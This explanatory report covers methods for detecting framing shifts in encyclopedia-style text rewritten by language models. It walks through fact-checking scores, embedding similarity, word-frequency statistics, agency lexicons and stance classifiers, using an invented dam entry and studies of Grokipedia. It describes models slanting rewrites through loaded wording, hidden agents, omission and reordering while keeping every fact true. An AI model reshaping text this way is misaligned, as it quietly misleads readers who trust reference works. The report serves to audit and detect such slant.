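# Detecting framing shifts, rather than factual errors, in reference text rewritten by language models

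## What is a framing shift, and why does a fact check miss it?

A reference text, such as an encyclopedia entry, is a work that people, and increasingly AI systems, consult as a neutral account of a subject. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write and rewrite these texts in bulk. Researchers have built automated checks for false statements that a rewrite may introduce. But a rewrite may also introduce a framing shift, a change that gives readers a different view of the subject even though every statement is true. For example, it may use warmer wording, leave out an awkward fact or move the good news to the top.

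The question became pressing when Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by a language model, began to compete with Wikipedia. *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions* (Batzdorfer and Tölkes, 2026) compares the two encyclopedias' entries on cities. According to the paper, Grokipedia's makers designed it to counter what they see as Wikipedia's biases. In October 2025, 174 of the Grokipedia entries compared carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, but by December none did. An encyclopedia meant to correct another will differ from it on purpose, so readers need to know which way it differs as well as whether its facts are correct.

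### Framing, slant and error

Later studies often return to the definition in *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which tried to give a loosely used word one meaning. To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", so that the text promotes a particular account of what the problem is, what caused it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Making information more salient means making it more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, which writers can do through placement, repetition or ties to symbols that readers already know. Entman also holds that what a text leaves out may guide readers as much as what it includes. Framing makes one reading of the facts more likely through the choice of which facts to include, how to word them and where to put them.

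Entman illustrates framing with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 and to choose between two programmes against it. The first programme was preferred to a gamble with the same expected outcome by 72 per cent of people when its result was described as "200 people will be saved", but by 22 per cent when the same result was described as "400 people will die". Both descriptions are true. Entman cautions that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect, because readers bring their own beliefs.

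A framing shift is any difference in framing between a source text and a model's rewrite of it. The term is neutral, since the source may have been lopsided and the rewrite a fair correction. Slant is framing that consistently favours one side, across a text or a whole corpus. A model that made ten shifts in an entry, five towards each side, would change the framing a good deal without slanting it, while a model that faithfully copied a slanted entry would pass on the slant without any shift. Factual errors are simpler, since a checker can usually settle them by comparing one statement with the evidence.

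Measuring slant also requires something to compare the text with. Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *What Drives Media Slant?*, scored newspapers by how often they used phrases typical of Republican or Democratic politicians. The scores compare newspapers with one another but don't measure how far any of them is from unbiased reporting. Someone auditing a rewrite has a slight advantage because the source text provides a baseline, though it may not be neutral.

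### Four devices and one dam

A writer can shift a frame in four main ways without changing the truth of any statement. Word choice replaces one label with another for the same thing. For example, "death tax" and "estate tax" name the same American levy, but Gentzkow and Shapiro's procedure identified the first as strongly Republican and the second as strongly Democratic. Agency is who the grammar of a sentence presents as acting and responsible. Omission and addition change which facts appear. Order changes where facts appear, and therefore how salient they are. For wording, agency and order, *Recognizing Is Not Reversing* (Liu, 2026) expresses the condition that the facts stay the same as F(y) = F(x), where F(x) is the list of facts in the source x and F(y) is the list in the rewrite y.

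Real rewrites tend to mix the devices. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compares two one-sentence summaries of the same BBC article. The human summary reports that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A model's summary describes the country as "hit by a growing scandal" over meat products. The model replaced the study and the species with a judgement. Pastorino and Moosavi count both summaries as compatible with the facts, and note that the standard measures of summary quality barely detect the difference.

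An invented entry makes it easier to see each device alone.

> The Velm Dam, operated by Velm Power, supplies electricity to 400,000 homes. The company spent double the budget on construction. Velm Power relocated 1,200 people for the reservoir and paid them compensation. Flood damage downstream has halved since the dam opened. The river's fish stocks have fallen by 40 per cent since then. Inspectors found cracks in the wall, and the company repaired them.

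Apart from naming the operator, the entry states eight facts. Four of them favour Velm Power and four do not.

| Favours the operator | Does not favour the operator |
|---|---|
| Power for 400,000 homes | Cost double the budget |
| Compensation paid | 1,200 people relocated |
| Flood damage halved | Fish stocks down 40 per cent |
| Cracks repaired | Cracks found |

If the eight facts are numbered in order of appearance, each group has an average position of 4.5, so neither group is placed more prominently.

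Now suppose that a model rewrites the entry in the operator's favour, using one device at a time. With word choice alone, three words change in the first half, and the last three sentences stay as they were:

> The Velm Dam, which the company Velm Power operates, supplies vital electricity to 400,000 homes. The company invested double the budget in construction. Velm Power moved 1,200 people for the reservoir and paid them compensation.

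Electricity has become vital, spending has become investment, and relocation has become a mere move. For agency, the model leaves the vocabulary almost alone and changes the grammar of two sentences:

> Construction cost double the budget. For the reservoir, 1,200 people were relocated, and Velm Power paid them compensation.

The company still operates the dam, pays compensation and repairs cracks. It no longer overspends, and it no longer relocates anyone. Those things merely happen. For omission, two sentences go:

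> The Velm Dam, run by the company Velm Power, supplies electricity to 400,000 homes. Velm Power relocated 1,200 people for the reservoir and paid them compensation. Flood damage downstream has halved since the dam opened. Inspectors found cracks in the wall, and the company repaired them.

The budget and the fish have disappeared. For order, the model keeps all six sentences word for word and only moves them:

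> The Velm Dam, which the company Velm Power operates, supplies electricity to 400,000 homes. Flood damage downstream has halved since the dam opened. Inspectors found cracks in the wall, and the company repaired them. Velm Power relocated 1,200 people for the reservoir and paid them compensation. The company spent double the budget on construction. The river's fish stocks have fallen by 40 per cent since the opening.

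Someone who stops after two sentences now learns about power and flood protection and nothing else.

### What an automated fact check does

Most automated fact checks of long texts follow a design from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. A language model first splits the text into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information. A second step looks up each atomic fact in a knowledge source that the user trusts, such as Wikipedia, and labels it as supported or not supported. The score is the supported share:

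factual precision = (atomic facts that the knowledge source supports) ÷ (all atomic facts in the text)

Min and colleagues built the method to catch invented claims, and it catches many. Biographies written by the ChatGPT of early 2023 scored 58 per cent when people checked them, and the best automated version of the method came within two percentage points of the human scores. To audit a rewrite, one can use the original text as the knowledge source and test whether it supports each atomic fact in the new version.

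Fact checkers see only what remains after the text is split, and one current method removes loaded words during that step. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) instruct their splitting model to keep only the factual core of a sentence that mixes fact and opinion, so "The innovative Company X released Product Y" becomes "Company X released Product Y". Opinions with a named holder survive in a flatter form. For example, critics who described a film as thrilling become critics who "expressed a positive view". In the dam entry with the changed words, this rule would remove "vital" before checking starts, and everything left in the entry follows from the source.

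A fact check can flag a loaded adjective if the splitter keeps it. Min and colleagues examined a sample of 30 facts that their human checkers had marked as unsupported in text from the AI search engine Perplexity. About one in six was a subjective statement, such as a journalist's praise repeated without attribution. The check would probably still miss "invested" and "moved", because each is a passable paraphrase of the verb it replaced.

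The agency version passes for a different reason, which is that a source that supports a claim also supports a weaker version of it. If Velm Power relocated 1,200 people, then it is true that 1,200 people were relocated. The omission version contains six of the eight facts and the source supports all six, so the score is again 100 per cent, because the formula doesn't count missing facts. Reordering the facts doesn't change the score either, because the order of addition doesn't affect a sum. Min and colleagues openly state their assumption that every atomic fact has equal weight, and *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version of the method, keeps it. In 1993 Entman criticised coders who tallied the positive and negative statements in a news text as if all of them were equally salient, and his objection applies equally to this scoring method.

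Unlike the other kinds of framing shift, an addition can be caught by checking the rewrite against the source. If the rewrite adds, truthfully, that the dam won an engineering prize, this check flags the statement because the source does not support it. A check against the whole of Wikipedia or the web may not. An auditor who wants to catch favourable additions therefore has to check against the source, and will also flag every legitimate update.

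Better models would not close the gap, because it comes from cutting the text into pieces. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, distinguishes soundness, which concerns what statements mean, from misleadingness, which concerns what a reader infers from them. Splitting a text may keep each part true but lose what the parts implied together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes an extreme case, a paragraph that combines facts about different people called Dick Hanley. The paragraph scores 100 per cent because Wikipedia supports every fact, but a reader could not learn the truth about any of these people from it. Min and colleagues warn that their score may not suit nuanced text or text with implicit deception.

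### The same check in reverse

The obvious fix is to compute a second score by running the comparison in reverse, splitting the source into atomic facts and testing whether the rewrite contains each one.

factual recall = (source facts that the rewrite contains) ÷ (all atomic facts in the source)

Min and colleagues left recall for later work, but they gave an example of why it matters. A model's biography of Mary I of England explains that her father's annulment removed her from the line of succession, but not how she was restored to it and became queen. The biography still has high factual precision. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) argues that omitting key information can be as harmful as inventing it, and proposes measuring the share of relevant atomic facts that a text includes. When a model writes from scratch, the hard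 part is deciding which facts are relevant. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) does this by retrieving documents on the topic and extracting facts from them. An auditor of rewrites can skip the retrieval, because the relevant facts are the ones in the source text.

Here are the dam rewrites under both checks.

| Device | Rewrite's facts that the source supports | Source facts that the rewrite contains |
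|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Agency | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8, or 6 of 8 if the list records who acted |
| Omission | 6 of 6 | 6 of 8 |
| Order | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The reverse check catches the omission but misses the changes in wording and order. Whether it catches the missing agent depends on how the splitter recorded the fact. If the splitter wrote "1,200 people were relocated", the rewrite contains that fact and passes. If it wrote "Velm Power relocated 1,200 people", a strict checker will flag that the rewrite no longer names who relocated them. The same applies to the overspending. Even with the stricter list, the check would miss a rewrite that kept the company in the sentence but moved it into a subordinate clause.

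Recall also doesn't show which side an omission favours. The score would still be 75 per cent if the model had dropped the flood protection and the compensation instead, to the operator's disadvantage. Jafari and colleagues refine recall by having a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance and for how central it is to the topic, so that losing a central fact lowers the score more. That makes sense for biographies, where few people would dispute that a queen's accession matters. It is riskier for contested subjects, because ranking facts by importance is a decision about salience and therefore a form of framing. If the rating model gave the budget and the fish a quarter of the weight of the other six facts, the omission version of the dam entry would score 6 ÷ 6.5, or 92 per cent, and the score would no longer reflect most of the loss.

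### Why similarity scores give size without direction

Some comparisons skip facts altogether and use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with related content receive vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the vectors of the two texts, a · b is their dot product and |a| is the length of a. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common.

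Batzdorfer and Tölkes applied this to 1,387 cities in the United States and Germany that had an entry in both Wikipedia and Grokipedia. They embedded every sentence, averaged the sentence vectors of each entry, giving longer sentences more weight, and compared the two averages. The mean similarity was 0.943 and the median 0.959, so the entries cover much the same ground. But these scores don't measure whether Grokipedia is more favourable to mayors, developers or anyone else. Cosine similarity stays the same when the two texts are swapped, and it doesn't take into account which side a text favours. A rewrite of the dam entry on behalf of Velm Power and another on behalf of the displaced villagers could be equally similar to the source. Averaging also discards sentence order, so this method would give the order version of the dam entry, which consists of the same six sentences, a similarity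 of exactly 1.

The 0.943 score is also less reassuring than it looks. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested a range of embedding models, including bge-base-en-v1.5, the one used in the city study. That model gave the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" a similarity of 0.88 with a true paraphrase and 0.96 with its own negation. This example is harsher than most. Across many pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the models placed the paraphrase closer than the negation about 77 per cent of the time. Scores for single sentences also aren't on the same scale as averages over whole entries. Still, if a model can score a flat contradiction at 0.96, a passage whose tone has changed could easily score high too. The appendix to *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similar result with another embedding model. Two long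 sentences that differ only by the words "very well" score 0.96, and negating one of them raises the score to 0.98. The appendix attributes this to cosine similarity handling small but important changes badly when they sit inside a longer block of text, as most framing edits do.

Embedding models can learn to distinguish arguments for a claim from arguments against it. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, gave models a claim and asked for arguments either supporting or attacking it. Without extra training, 39.7 per cent of the arguments returned by the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, were on the right topic but took the wrong side. Training on pairs of opposed arguments cut that to 2 per cent on similar data, but on another test set it raised the share of results about the wrong topic from 5.6 to 12.9 per cent. The trained model also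 needs to be given the claim, and an auditor of an encyclopedia seldom knows in advance which claim an edit will affect.

The direction that Batzdorfer and Tölkes report is an angle on a two-dimensional map whose axes have no political or moral meaning. They project the entries onto this map and measure the angle at which each city moves between its Grokipedia and its Wikipedia position. The angles cluster tightly around an average of about −94 degrees, so the differences between the encyclopedias have a pattern. When they varied the settings of the projection, however, the average ranged from roughly −156 to 156 degrees, while the size of the movements stayed fairly stable. They write that the validity of embeddings as a guide to neutrality needs further study.

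### Scoring the judgements

To establish which side an edit favours, a human coder, a language model or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into fixed categories) has to assess the text for that specifically. With a classifier, choosing the categories is a large part of the work. Batzdorfer and Tölkes used one to estimate how far each city entry dealt with refugees, asylum or shelter policy. Its output measures how relevant an entry is to those subjects, but not which side the entry takes.

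A few standard measures describe how good such judgements are. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserve the flag, and recall is the share of deserving items that the method flags. (Factual precision and factual recall apply the same two ideas to statements.) Chance-corrected agreement measures how far two coders agree beyond what luck would produce. The commonest version for two coders, Cohen's kappa, is

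κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so that coders who agree on 80 per cent of items, where guessing would give 50 per cent, score 0.6.

In Pastorino and Moosavi's study, a jury of three language models labelled news summaries as framed or not framed by majority vote. A linguist labelled 320 of the same summaries by hand, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. Kappa between the jury and the experts was 0.616, which counts as substantial agreement by a common rule of thumb. The experts confirmed 77.8 per cent of the summaries that the jury labelled framed (the jury's precision), and found framing in 16.3 per cent of those it labelled not framed.

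## How can changes in word choice and grammar be measured?

An auditor can count words and grammatical patterns in the two versions and compare the totals before asking anyone to judge the rewrite. Counting takes little effort, and anyone can repeat it and see which words produced a score. But someone first has to decide what to count. Researchers have taken their lists from the edits of Wikipedia volunteers and the speeches of American politicians, and more recently they have trained classifiers that don't need a list.

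### Words that Wikipedia's editors remove

Wikipedia keeps every past version of its articles, and editors often leave a comment explaining a change. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language* (2013), Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky used these records to find which words editors remove to make articles more neutral. They collected 7,464 articles whose neutrality someone had disputed. From these they kept 16,819 short edits whose comments mentioned NPOV (neutral point of view), Wikipedia's policy of representing significant published views fairly, in proportion and without taking sides.

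A sample of 100 edits contained two kinds of biased wording. One was labelled framing bias, a narrower use of the term than Entman's, and consisted of openly emphatic or one-sided words. It accounted for 57 of the edits. Nineteen of those removed an intensifier, such as "fantastic" in a description of an artist's reproductions. The other 38 removed a one-sided term, meaning one typical of one side in a dispute. For example, one edit changed a statement that Israeli forces "liberated" the eastern half of Jerusalem to say that they "captured" it.

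The remaining 43 edits concerned epistemological bias, which makes a claim seem more or less certain than it should. "The research revealed" presupposes that the finding is true, while "the research indicated" does not. "Claimed" casts doubt, unlike "stated", and "murdered" implies an unlawful and planned act, unlike "killed". A list of suspect words isn't enough to detect this kind of bias, because the same word may be fair in one sentence and biased in another. For example, "revealed" is fair if reliable sources agree on the finding.

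Recasens and colleagues also compiled a list of 654 words that editors had changed at least twice, in at least two articles. Two standard lists of emotional and subjective words lacked 433 of them, including "abortion", "same-sex" and "execute". These words carry no praise or insult, so a search for emotive language would miss them.

To test how well software could find such words, they trained a statistical model to pick out the one word an editor had changed in a sentence. The model was right in 34 per cent of sentences, compared with 2 per cent for random guessing and 10 per cent for Wikipedia's list of words to avoid. Online workers did the same task, and their most common answer was right 37 per cent of the time. The 654-word list hardly helped, apparently because it fitted the articles it came from too closely. People and software both had the most trouble with one-sided terms. In a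 sentence about Christians who "eschew orthodox theology", both picked "eschew", but the editor had replaced "orthodox" with "mainstream".

*Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues, 2019) introduced a much larger collection, the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, with about 180,000 pairs of sentences from before and after neutrality edits. The paper's detector used BERT, a 2018 language model that represents each word by a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. It picked the right word 76 per cent of the time, against 62 per cent for the 2013 approach on the same data and 54 per cent for online workers. Context explains part of the gain. In one example, the paper's system kept "dominant" where it described a boxer's winning performance but deleted it from a sentence about "dominant peoples" in Jewish history, whereas a fixed word list would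 have treated both uses alike.

These scores overstate how well the detectors would work in an audit, because every test sentence was known to contain exactly one word that an editor had changed, and an auditor would not know this. Pryzant and colleagues note that one-word edits make up only about a quarter of their collection and are probably the simplest cases. An editor's choice is also not the only right answer. In a small sample of their system's errors, they found that changes that differed from the editor's still produced a valid neutral version 80 per cent of the time.

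Other researchers classified whole sentences instead of searching for a single word. The classifier in *Neural Based Statement Classification for Biased Language* (Hube and Fetahu, 2018) reached a precision of 0.917 and clearly outperformed methods built on word lists. General-purpose language models have since largely replaced such specialised detectors, though early ones did poorly. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from 2023 and early 2024 on sentences from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus, half of them biased and half neutralised. The best combination of model and prompt was right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models relied too heavily on strong adjectives, and ChatGPT 3.5 called too many sentences biased while Mistral-Medium called too few. The three newer models in Liu's 2026 tests all detected loaded wording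 better than subtler changes of agency or order.

Word lists remain useful as a quick first pass, as long as the auditor runs them on both versions and looks only at the difference. Otherwise the auditor will attribute loaded words from the original to the rewrite. In the dam entry with the changed words, a list of intensifiers would probably catch "vital" but miss "invested" and "moved", which are ordinary verbs in most sentences.

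### Comparing word frequencies

An auditor with many rewrites can do without a ready-made list and look for words that the model uses more often than the sources did, but these words are hard to rank. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) shows this with US senators' speeches about abortion from 1999 and 2000. Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's put "to" at the top of the Democratic list and "the" at the top of the Republican one, because very common words produce large differences by chance. Ratios instead favour rare words. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby", an informative word, were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, but the ratio for "April" was even higher, at 7.4.

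Their solution, weighted log-odds, makes two corrections. It adds a quantity of imaginary background text, called a prior, to both sides, which pulls small differences towards zero. It then divides the result by its own uncertainty. For a single word, the difference is

δ = ln[(y₁ + a) ÷ (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) ÷ (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

and the score is approximately

z = δ ÷ √[1 ÷ (y₁ + a) + 1 ÷ (y₂ + a)]

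Here y₁ is the number of times the word occurs in the rewrites and n₁ is the total number of words in them, while y₂ and n₂ are the same counts for the sources. The prior contains A words, and this word accounts for a of them. Each bracket in the formula for δ gives the odds of finding this word rather than any other.

Suppose a word occurs 60 times in 100,000 words of rewrites, 20 times in 100,000 words of sources, and 10 times in the prior's 50,000 words. Adding the prior's counts to each set gives odds of 70 ÷ 149,930 in the rewrites and 30 ÷ 149,970 in the sources, so δ is about 0.85. The uncertainty is √(1/70 + 1/30), or about 0.22, which gives a z-score of about 3.9. By convention, a score above 1.96 or below −1.96 is considered unlikely to be due to chance.

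For a word that is twenty times rarer throughout, with 3 uses in the rewrites, 1 in the sources and a prior of 0.5, δ is still 0.85 but z is only 0.9. The rewrites use both words three times as often as the sources do, but only the common word provides enough evidence to report.

Monroe and colleagues took their prior from Senate speeches on all topics, which removed words such as "the", "you" and "of" from the top of the Republican list and brought in "alive", "infant" and "brutal". For an encyclopedia, a large sample of ordinary entries could serve the same purpose. Monroe and colleagues advise against the common practice of deleting all grammatical words beforehand, because this would also remove "her", a word with obvious political content in a debate about abortion. Grammatical words are also useful for auditing rewrites, because "was" and "were" will become more frequent if a model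 often turns active sentences into passive ones.

The method can detect almost nothing in a single entry. The dam's source text has 64 words, none of them "vital", and the rewrite uses the word once. With a prior of one "vital" in 50,000 words, δ is 0.69 and z is 0.6. The model would have to add the word about eight times, to sources that didn't contain it, before z clearly passed 1.96. That could easily happen across a few hundred entries about infrastructure. Checking 10,000 words at the 1.96 cut-off may flag as many as 500 by chance, so a stricter threshold makes sense. It also helps to count how many entries contain a flagged word, because the formula does not distinguish 60 uses in one long entry from one use in each of 60 entries.

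Someone still has to read the sentences to determine whom a high-scoring word favours. "Vital" helps the dam's operator in "vital electricity" but would help its opponents in "vital wetlands".

### Phrases from partisan speech

Gentzkow and Shapiro measured the political direction of word choice by comparing speakers whose politics were already known. They searched the 2005 Congressional Record for phrases that one party used much more often than the other, and kept 500 two-word and 500 three-word phrases. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times.

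For each phrase, they then fitted a line relating how often a member of Congress used it to the share of the vote that George W. Bush had won in that member's district or state. The slope of the line, b, is positive if members from more Republican areas used the phrase more. The intercept, c, is the frequency that the line predicts where Bush's share is zero. If f is how often a newspaper uses the phrase, the newspaper's score is

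score = Σ b(f − c) ÷ Σ b²

where Σ means adding up over all 1,000 phrases. The score estimates how Republican the newspaper's district would be if the newspaper were a member of Congress. Phrases with steep slopes count most, and a phrase that both sides use equally counts for nothing.

The scores are noisy. When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the formula to the members of Congress themselves, the scores had a correlation of 0.61 with the members' actual ideology, which means that ideology explains 37 per cent of the variation (0.61 squared). They infer that the other 63 per cent or so is noise, and that the same share of the variation among newspapers probably is too. The newspapers' scores had a correlation of 0.40 with readers' own ratings of the newspapers.

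A more basic problem is also that partisan phrases often reflect what people talk about, not how they describe it. "Rosa Parks" is on the list as a Democratic phrase and "Grand Ole Opry" as a Republican one, though neither is a slanted name for anything. Gentzkow and Shapiro had to exclude the newspaper *Chicago Defender* because its score was more than 13 standard deviations from the average. A large part of its count came from "African American", which liberal members of Congress used more often. For the same reason, a neutral entry on the civil rights movement would look left-wing.

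Comparing a rewrite with its source removes much of this problem, since both cover the same topic, but the problem returns when the model adds material. An auditor could be stricter and keep only rival names for the same thing, such as "death tax" and "estate tax", or "personal accounts" and "private accounts". In 2005 the consultant Frank Luntz advised Republicans to say "personal", never "private", when discussing the reform of state pensions. This restriction would leave few phrases to compare.

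Such lists also become outdated, and they work only for one country's politics. None of the 2005 phrases would help much with the dam. But researchers studying American politics still use such lists to check less transparent methods. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared a classifier's results on politicians' biographies with counts from a newer list covering the Congresses from 1995 to early 2017.

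### Who acts in the sentence

The simplest measure of a change in who appears responsible is the share of sentences in the passive voice. None of the word counts above was designed to detect such a change. *Linguistic Passiveness in Earnings Calls and Stock Returns* (2026) gives three examples. "The analysts revised the forecast" names the actor as the subject, "The forecast was revised by the analysts" moves the actor to the end, and "The forecast was revised" omits the actor. The study uses PassivePy, a program that applies five rules to the grammatical structure of a sentence, to find passive sentences, then divides their number by the total number of sentences.

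That calculation treats the last two versions alike, though only one of them leaves out who did the revising. An auditor interested in responsibility should therefore separately count passives that name no actor. These may be nearly all the passives in a text. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of research papers about generative AI in universities, found 800 passives, of which 780 named no actor. The study describes its automated counts as imprecise.

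The same study found 1,152 nominalisations connected with responsibility. A nominalisation is a noun that stands in for an action, such as "verification" for "someone verifies". According to the study, these obscured responsibility more than the passives did. "Verification is essential" doesn't specify who would check claims against their sources, but a count of passives misses it because it has no passive verb. Such a count also misses "Construction cost double the budget" in the dam entry for the same reason.

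A more detailed approach is to look up what each verb implies about the people involved. Researchers call these implications connotation frames and usually record three of them. Agency is how much the subject acts deliberately and in control, power is who is in the stronger position, and sentiment is whether the verb portrays someone positively or negatively. *A Framework for the Computational Linguistic Analysis of Dehumanization* (2020) describes a 2017 agency lexicon of nearly 2,000 verbs, in which someone who "searched for" a thing has high agency and someone who "waited for" it has low agency. Power and agency can differ. In "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), she is the one acting, but the verb implies that he has more power.

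Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, applied such lexicons to 16,058 articles about battles in 20 language editions of Wikipedia. Their software, RIVETER, first identifies the subject, verb and object of each sentence and who the pronouns refer to. It then looks up the verb in a lexicon of more than 1,700 entries, which assigns +1, 0 or −1 to each party for each of the three qualities. In "Jack trapped Alice", Jack scores higher than Alice for both power and agency. Because the lexicon is in English, they first translated the articles from the other editions into English. They also translated the English articles into Spanish and back, so that all the texts had been translated.

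One study compared how each edition portrayed its own country's side and the enemy in the same battle. Many editions portrayed the two differently, but some unexpectedly gave their own side less power and agency than the enemy. When an edition's own community had taken no part in a war, its account was much like the others. The comparison has to be within the same battle because the winner naturally "captures" and "defeats" more, and this could be mistaken for framing. An auditor can avoid the same mistake by comparing a rewrite with its source, as long as both cover the same events.

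However, a fixed score per verb is crude. *Contextual Affective Analysis* gives the example of "deserve", since a person may deserve a medal or a prison sentence. To address this, *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) had people rate 300 verbs, each in three contexts, using whole sentences from newspapers, such as one in which a firefighter rescues a boy. The raters often disagreed, but the paper argues that very high agreement would have suggested an oversimplified task.

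The agency score for the dam entry depends heavily on how an auditor combines the scores for individual verbs. In the source text, the company is the subject of four verbs (spent, relocated, paid and repaired). In the agency version, it is the subject of only two (paid and repaired). If a lexicon gives the subject of each of these verbs +1 for agency, the company's total falls from 4 to 2, but its average per verb stays at 1.

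| Measure | Source text | Agency version |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with a passive main verb | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Verbs with the company as subject | 4 | 2 |
| Average agency score of those verbs | 1 | 1 |

The passive count detects the relocation but not the overspending, while the number of verbs detects both. The average detects neither, because it excludes verbs that have lost their subjects. The original RIVETER reports only such averages, but Xia and Gomez-Zara modified it to keep every verb along with its sentence. An auditor of rewrites would need to do the same.

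Even the best of these measures doesn't show which side a change favors. The rewrite names the company as the doer of fewer actions, but being named can bring credit or blame. If the rewrite had instead hidden who paid the compensation and who repaired the cracks, the company's count would also have fallen from four to two, but the change would have made the company look worse. Someone therefore has to judge whether each missing action was to the company's credit.

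### Asking a classifier what the author supports

An entailment classifier makes that judgement directly. It is a language model that takes two pieces of text, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true given the premise. The premise is the sentence under study, and the hypothesis can be any short statement about it, so an auditor can look for a new kind of slant by writing a new hypothesis. For the dam, the hypothesis might be "The author of this text supports Velm Power".

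Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, trained two such classifiers for political text. The larger has 304 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the smaller has 86 million, few enough to run on an ordinary laptop. Commercial chatbots often change or disappear, but these classifiers are open and their makers keep old versions available, so another auditor can repeat a measurement exactly. The training data consist of 201,691 documents, including social media posts, news articles and newsletters from members of Congress, paired with 852 hypotheses. About a third of the documents are about stance, with hypotheses such as "The author of this text believes climate change is a serious concern". When tested on hypotheses that were not in their training data, the classifiers did as well as or better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading language model of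 the time.

The classifier has only two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", and the second covers both neutral texts and texts that contradict the hypothesis. So a low probability that the author supports conservatives doesn't mean that the author opposes them. Koch and Posztos therefore test each sentence against two hypotheses, that the author supports conservatives and that the author supports liberals. They subtract the second probability from the first, average the differences over the entry, and compare Grokipedia's average with Wikipedia's.

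One of their examples is about Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law in 2019 that bans abortion once a heartbeat is detectable. Wikipedia's sentence only reports the signing, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.000005 that its author supports conservatives. Grokipedia's sentence begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate", and the probability is 0.9999996. When scores are this close to 0 or 1, the average over an entry is roughly the share of its sentences that trigger the classifier.

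But Grokipedia's sentence both adds a fact, that DeWine has long campaigned against abortion, and uses his own side's name for that campaign. Recasens and colleagues' collection of one-sided terms includes "pro-life", which a Wikipedia editor had changed to "anti-abortion". The classifier returns one number for both differences. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that it "cannot tell taking sides from describing positions". They point out that even on Wikipedia, scores are higher for politicians who voted more conservatively, which suggests that the classifier responds to the positions an entry describes.

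The training data probably contribute to this confusion. The opinions in a tweet or newsletter are usually the author's, so opinionated words are good evidence of what the author thinks, but an encyclopedia mostly reports other people's opinions. Burnham and colleagues met a similar problem with quote tweets, in which one person comments on another's post and the text may contain two opposing views. On their accuracy scale, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for guessing, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 0.29 on these tweets, while their own classifiers, trained partly on such material, scored 0.62 and 0.88. So a classifier can learn to attribute opinions to the right person, and similar training might work for encyclopedia sentences if someone labelled enough of them.

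Borderline sentences may be a weak point too. To clean their data, Burnham and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 label every document again and discarded those where it disagreed with the original label. This removed mistakes, but probably also many of the ambiguous texts that most resemble a subtle change of framing.

Comparing two versions of a text reduces the confusion between describing a view and endorsing it, but only if both versions describe the same positions. Suppose a ten-sentence biography has one sentence about the subject's conservative views that scores 0.9, and the other nine sentences score 0. The average is 0.09. If a rewrite of the same length has three such sentences, the average rises to 0.27, even if all three are worded neutrally. An auditor would see a shift to the right caused entirely by added information.

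One partial remedy is to change a single word and run the classifier again. If replacing "pro-life" with "anti-abortion" in DeWine's sentence made the score fall sharply, the label would be the likely cause of the high score, but if the score stayed close to 1, the label could not be the main reason. This works only when the auditor already suspects a particular word. Koch and Posztos conclude that, for a whole encyclopedia, only people or models that annotate individual sentences can separate endorsement from description.

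## How can omission, addition and reordering be measured?

In the biography example, the classifier's score rose because the rewrite contained more facts of one kind, even though their wording was neutral. An auditor can separate changes of information from changes of wording by using fact alignment, which pairs each fact in one version with its counterpart in the other. Facts left without a counterpart are those the rewrite dropped or added. The auditor then labels every fact by whom it favours and checks whether the omissions, additions and reordering help one side.

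### Pairing the facts

Matching passages across language editions of Wikipedia by hand is slow and requires someone who reads both languages, according to *MultiWiki* (2019), a project that matched whole passages. Samir, Park and colleagues (2024) automated the comparison fact by fact in *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages*. Their method, InfoGap, compares biographies in the English, French and Russian editions. Comparing a rewrite with a source in the same language is easier, but the steps are the same.

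First, a language model splits both texts into atomic facts. Samir and colleagues gave GPT-4 whole paragraphs instead of single sentences so that it could identify whom a pronoun referred to.

If each version contains 200 facts, there are 40,000 possible pairs, too many for a language model to read. The program therefore narrows the search to two candidates for each fact. It turns each fact into an embedding and looks for the most similar facts in the other version, searching only the paragraphs that best match the one the fact came from. It lowers the scores of facts that resemble nearly everything, for example because they mention the same people as the rest of the article.

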